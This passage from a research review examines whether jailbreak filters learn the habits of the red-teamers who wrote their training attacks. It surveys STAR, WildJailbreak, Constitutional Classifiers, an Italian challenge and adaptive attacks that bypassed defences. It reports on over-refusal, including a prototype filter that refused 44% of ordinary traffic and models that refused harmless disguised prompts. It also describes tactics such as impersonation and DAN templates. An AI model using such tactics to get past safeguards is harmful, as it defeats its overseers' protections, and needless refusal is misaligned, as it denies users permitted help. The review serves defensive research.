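A persistent attacker can therefore defeat a filter that has learned no one's habits, so a successful adaptive attack isn't evidence that a model learned its writers' habits. But if a filter does rely on a writer's habit, such as a marker phrase, anyone who can test the filter may soon discover that leaving the phrase out gets an attack through, including the person who used it in the training data. The filter then offers little protection against these people, even if it performs well on familiar attacks.

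Nie and colleagues' reserved writers adapted to the model used in that round, since they saw its probabilities and could try up to ten times, but the final models were tested on a fixed set of their statements. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors attacked the finished filter and saw its score change as they typed, but the filter had probably been trained on their writing. Neither study gave new people free access to the finished model, as a public chatbot does.

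Fomin also warns that his test does not measure resistance to adaptive attackers. His classifier flagged 71% of the LLMail-Inject emails without training on that dataset, but participants had written those emails against other defences. Someone attacking his classifier directly could learn what the other 29% had in common and send only emails of that kind. He cites a 2025 project in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks. He contrasts his aim with that of projects such as Constitutional Classifiers, which prepare for determined attackers.

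In large public challenges, strangers attack a finished defence and can keep adjusting their attacks, so the results reflect both unfamiliar writers and repeated adjustment. Some participants have generally got through, often after many attempts. This shows how hard it is to stop every attack, but not whether the defence had learned its red-teamers' habits. Each participant's first attempt would be more informative, because they have not yet had a chance to adapt. If newcomers' first attempts succeeded much more often than those of equally skilled people who wrote the training data, that would suggest the defence had learned the writers' habits.

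## Whether more varied writers or machine-written attacks solve the problem

If a model learns the habits of the people who wrote its training attacks, the developer can try to change who writes them. It can limit each person's share, recruit a wider range of people, borrow tactics from ordinary users' conversations, or have a language model write the attacks. Researchers have tried all four, but most studies measured either how varied the attacks were or how well a trained model resisted them, not both.

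### Limiting each person's share

A cap on the number of attacks per writer is the easiest of these remedies to apply, since it needs only writer IDs. If a developer kept at most 100 attacks per writer from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the 50 busiest writers would contribute 5,000 attacks and the other 274 about 7,800. By the measure 1 / Σ w², the pool would then be equivalent to at most about 227 equally productive writers, compared with at most 77 without the cap. The cap would remove two thirds of the data, which may be acceptable if many of the removed attacks came from a template.

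There is little evidence that caps improve a trained model. Arango and colleagues' classifiers trained with caps caught more hate but also flagged far more harmless tweets, and reweighting whole datasets, a related step, did not help Fomin's classifier.

### Recruiting different people and varying their instructions

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind exercise that changed both the writers and their instructions. The 225 participants wrote 8,360 conversations in January 2024, each meant to make a chatbot break a safety rule. They averaged about 37 conversations each, compared with 120 for Anthropic's workers, and their pay depended on time, so nobody gained by rushing. The team recruited for a mix of genders and ethnicities, but everyone lived in the United States and wrote in English.

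Software generated new instructions for every attempt, with a randomly chosen rule to break, level of aggression and kind of use to imitate, and sometimes a demographic group to target. Writers chose only the topic. Someone who would otherwise write about bank robberies all day can't do so under these conditions, which weakens the link between a person and a theme. The method also yields writing by the same person under many different instructions, which researchers need to tell a writer's habits from artifacts of the procedure.

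Weidinger and colleagues tested whether this broadened the attacks by sorting conversations from four sources into twenty clusters by meaning. The sources were their own conversations, Anthropic's 2022 attacks, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The figures below are calculated from their counts. The second row applies 1 / Σ w² to clusters instead of writers, so a higher number means a more even spread.

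| | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations compared | 3,976 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,165 |
| Equally full clusters the spread is worth | 7.4 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Share in the three clusters on bias, racism and demographic hate | 51% | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| Share in the clusters on advice and on images or software | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 44% |

STAR's attacks were spread slightly less evenly across subjects than Anthropic's, because the team had directed participants to concentrate on hate speech and stereotypes. The instructions let the team control the subject matter, but the more varied pool of participants didn't produce a wider range of subjects. All three groups of red-teamers also largely missed the areas where users had reported the most failures. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because many of those users weren't attacking anything and STAR's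 participants couldn't upload files.

The exercise directly tested whether a writer's background matters. Members of the targeted demographic group wrote about half of the attacks on it, and outsiders wrote the rest. Members made the chatbot break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. Background mattered more among the people who judged the conversations. Those from the targeted group thought the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for the others.

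Recruiting for variety therefore changed the labels more clearly than the attacks, although Weidinger and colleagues compared how successful the two groups' attacks were, not how they were worded. They didn't train a model on the conversations, so the effect on robustness is unknown. The attacks took 1,614 hours, or about 12 minutes each, and the ratings took just as long.

### A structured challenge in Italian

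Researchers can also widen the pool of writers by recruiting in another language. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 students on a master's course in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva, a small model trained on Italian and English. They divided the students into groups and assigned them tasks from a list of nine, such as eliciting gender bias or revealing a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of the attacks succeeded.

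The researchers labelled each conversation using a list of 50 techniques in seven families. The length of the list is weak evidence of variety among the 48 students, because the researchers had drawn it largely from earlier research and refined it using these same conversations. Many students favoured the same techniques. Impersonation or a fictional scenario appeared in 51% of conversations, and 36 of the 48 students tried the same way of making a request look innocent. Some also reused well-known prompts from the internet. Writing in a new language evidently doesn't guarantee new techniques, particularly when the writers are classmates who have read the same websites.

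Sorokoletova and colleagues considered the dataset too small to train a detector, so they instead put their list of techniques into GPT-5's instructions and asked it to detect attacks. It detected 78% of 91 successful attacks with the list and 66% without. With the list, it caught 13 attacks it had otherwise missed and missed two it had otherwise caught, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the list was partly based on the attacks in the test, and the test contained no harmless conversations, so the list may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation an attack.

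### Tactics from real users, recombined by machine

Some of the millions of people who talk to chatbots try to get around the safeguards without being hired to. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, describes a way to turn those attempts into training data.

The team took messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations, using only conversations that a moderation tool had flagged. They kept the roughly 17,000 prompts that drew a harmful reply from a model with light safety training. After reading about 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics by hand. They then used GPT-4 to separate each prompt's underlying request from the tactics that disguised it, across the full set, and to describe any new tactics. Merging similar descriptions left 5,688 distinct tactics.

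In the second stage, a language model received a plain request and two to seven tactics drawn at random, and rewrote the request using them. Filters removed results that had drifted off topic or become harmless. The resulting training set, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers, in four parts:

| | Plain | Disguised with users' tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless | 50,050 | 78,706 |

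The bottom right cell is unusual because it puts the same tactics under both labels, much as the hate-speech analysts' small edits did on *Dynabench*.

The team trained versions of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak to find out what each part contributed. The first three columns show how often each version complied with harmful prompts, and the last two show how often it refused harmless ones. "DAN" prompts are jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared.

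| Safety data added | HarmBench requests | WildJailbreak test attacks | DAN prompts | Refused: harmless but disguised | Refused: harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Both plain parts | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Both disguised parts | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
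| Disguised harmful part only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. XSTest barely detected the problem, because its prompts contain alarming words rather than jailbreak tactics. A developer who used only XSTest would have concluded the training did little damage.

The DAN column is more surprising. The version trained only on harmful prompts was the best at stopping attacks from WildJailbreak's own generator, letting through 0.2%, but it complied with 37% of the DAN prompts. Adding harmless prompts cut that to 14%. This would make sense if the first version had learned to recognise the generator's disguises, and the harmless prompts then made the model base its refusals on the request itself. The versions may also have differed in how much safety data they received,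 and Llama 2 is an old, small model, so the experiment is worth repeating. The result is still some of the best evidence that using the same wording in both harmful and harmless training prompts helps against attacks from other sources.

The main experiments don't isolate the value of having thousands of tactics. They vary the kind and amount of data. Adding 2,000 safety examples already made a large difference, but about 60,000 were needed for the best results. Comparing, say, 50 tactics with 5,000 at the same amount of data would show whether the variety of the users' tactics made the difference.

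### Questions written by a model, or with its help

Developers can also have a model write the attacks from start to finish. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) did this for reading comprehension in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*. They used a small set of human-written adversarial questions to build a system that chose passages, picked out possible answers, wrote questions for them, and filtered or relabelled the results.

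Adding machine-written questions to the training data raised the best score on a test of human-written attacks by 3.7 points and improved results on nine of twelve outside datasets. Crowdworkers trying to fool the models trained with these questions succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without them. The machine-written questions therefore made the human-written ones more useful, at least for the small models of 2021.

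The same group soon became less enthusiastic about removing people altogether. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues argue that purely synthetic questions limit variety because a model writes all of them. They propose a compromise in which a model suggests a question and a worker accepts, edits or ignores it.

The suggestions helped workers write questions faster and fool the target model more often. Without them, workers took a median of 62 seconds per question and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With one version that suggested both difficult questions and answers, they took 44 seconds and succeeded 9.5% of the time. A model trained on the assisted questions scored higher on attacks against RoBERTa (30.3, up from 26.9) but lower on the twelve outside datasets (55.2, down from 58.8).

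Bartolo and colleagues tried fifteen kinds of assistance for workers who were attacking a target model, and all fifteen gave lower average scores on the outside datasets than unassisted attacks did. The suggestions may have narrowed what people wrote. But when workers had no target model to fool, all three kinds of assistance tested slightly raised the outside scores, so suggestions don't always lower them. Another possible explanation for the lower scores is that the assisted attacks concentrated more on the target's weak spots, as Kaushik and colleagues' successful attacks did.

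### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing human-written attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) mention that training on successful red-teaming attacks did not generalise reliably in their early experiments, for example from ordinary text to code. They start instead from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content a filter should block and the kinds it should allow. For chemical weapons, the filter should block content about acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

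A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for both lists. Other steps translate, paraphrase or disguise them, and another system generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The developers add harmless text from outside contractors, then train one filter to check prompts and another to check the assistant's answers as it writes them.

Because one model writes both the harmful and the harmless examples, its style should reveal little about the label. The contractors' text could partly undo this if people wrote much of the harmless data and a model wrote most of the attacks. A filter might then learn to associate human writing with harmless text and miss attacks written by people, as real ones are. Sharma and colleagues don't test for this, but their filters' performance against outside attackers suggests that any such effect is limited.

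A bug-bounty programme to test a prototype invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 by getting the guarded assistant to answer ten dangerous questions with a single strategy. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying, but none of their 113 reports showed the assistant answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

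The prototype, however, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. An improved version focused on chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. With its filters, the assistant blocked 95% of a set of mostly machine-assembled attacks, compared with 14% without them. The bounty participants never attacked this improved version directly.

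Sharma and colleagues reran a tenth of the participants' prompts, which gives some idea of how well an improved filter blocks attacks from people who can't adapt to it. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against the assistant alone and 0.5% with the prototype. Even fewer succeeded against a version with the improved method, which refused about 1.7% of traffic, so the prototype's heavy refusals don't explain the whole result.

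Variety seems to have helped here too. Robustness generally rose as the developers used more ways of transforming the synthetic examples. They ran that comparison on a quarter of the full training data, so the improvement probably didn't come from more data.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which judges each answer together with its prompt. A check that uses very little compute runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. The table compares it with earlier versions. In the table, a serious failure is a strategy that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

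| | Previous generation | Judges prompt and answer together | Two-stage version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by red-teamers | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious failures found | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Failures per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The failures are so few that the ranking is uncertain. Even if the final version were no better than the previous generation, it would have had about a 15% chance of doing this well in comparison. The low refusal rate is more certain, and a filter that blocked everything suspicious would be unlikely to achieve it. The filters can still be broken. Four strategies against the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, and experts working outside the bounty programme later found strategies that did the same against the two-stage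 version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Whether a model is a narrower writer than a crowd

A model can generate a million attacks, but it still counts as one writer by the measure used for writer pools. If it overuses a phrase, there are no other writers' prompts to dilute it. AdvBench's many near-copies show how severe the repetition can be. Limited coverage is a stronger objection than repetitive wording, because having the model also write harmless prompts can stop a filter from relying on its phrasing but can't add a technique that the model never produces.

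*WildTeaming at Scale* counts the tactics in prompts from several sources. The researchers had GPT-4 list the tactics, then merged those with similar descriptions.

| Source | Who wrote the prompts | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of Anthropic's training data | Hired crowdworkers | 500 | 1.8 | 66 |
| PAIR | A language model, revising its attacks | 400 | 4.6 | 162 |
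| DAN collection | People sharing jailbreaks | 666 | 6.6 | 510 |
| Chatbot conversations | Ordinary users | 16,854 | 6.3 | 5,688 |

The model was more varied than the crowdworkers and much less varied than the jailbreak enthusiasts, so the answer depends on which people it is compared with. Anthropic's workers often made blunt, undisguised requests, which accounts for much of their low count. Of every 100 tactics GPT-4 found in their prompts, 7.5 were distinct, not far below PAIR's 8.7. The last row isn't directly comparable because its sample is much larger and the team had selected those prompts for getting past a model.

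Machine methods also differ greatly in how varied their attacks are. *WildTeaming at Scale* compared several successful attacks on the same request, using a similarity score where identical texts get 1. AutoDAN, which evolves new attacks from human-written ones, scored between 0.96 and 0.97, PAIR about 0.79, and WildTeaming about 0.72. Giving the model a different handful of human tactics each time made it repeat itself less.

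But WildTeaming didn't preserve all of the users' variety. Its successful attacks on each model contained only 39 to 61 distinct tactics, although it could draw on thousands. Some of the missing tactics may not have worked, and the test covered just 159 requests. The rewriting model may also have a habit of turning different tactics into similar text.

In a small comparison from the Italian challenge, attacks that used triggers found by automated search succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations (24%), compared with 6% to 17% for the students' other approaches. Success rates don't measure variety, so a developer who used them alone to choose between people and machines could end up with effective attacks that are all alike.

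### Which remedies have faced new writers

The clearest test was of Anthropic's filters. Cunningham and colleagues assembled about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract dangerous information, all from red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train the filters. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a simple classifier that reads the assistant's internal state. They had set the classifier to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the low success rate didn't come from excessive refusals.

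Many of these attacks would have failed without the classifier, so it didn't necessarily catch 98.6% of the ones that would have worked. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, only 14% succeeded against the assistant alone. If these attacks were similar, the classifier stopped about nine in ten of those that would otherwise have worked. The result shows good protection against new red-teamers, but Cunningham and colleagues give no matching figure for those whose exchanges were used in training, so we can't tell whether familiar red-teamers would have done worse.

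The bounty programmes add people who could keep adjusting their attacks. Participants in the first programme were new to the prototype, which had been trained on attacks written by models. Some may have returned to attack later versions with more experience, but their earlier exchanges may have been used to train those versions.

The evidence for the other remedies is weaker. Bartolo and colleagues had crowdworkers attack their question-answering models, but some of those workers may have helped write the human questions from which the synthetic ones were generated. Training on WildJailbreak improved resistance to DAN prompts written by other people, but users had probably pasted some of the same prompts into the conversations that supplied its tactics. Arango and colleagues tested their capped training data on a separate collection of tweets, but the topics and labels changed along with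 the authors. STAR and the Italian challenge produced no trained model to test, so it is still unknown whether recruiting more varied people makes a model safer against attacks from people who didn't write its training data.
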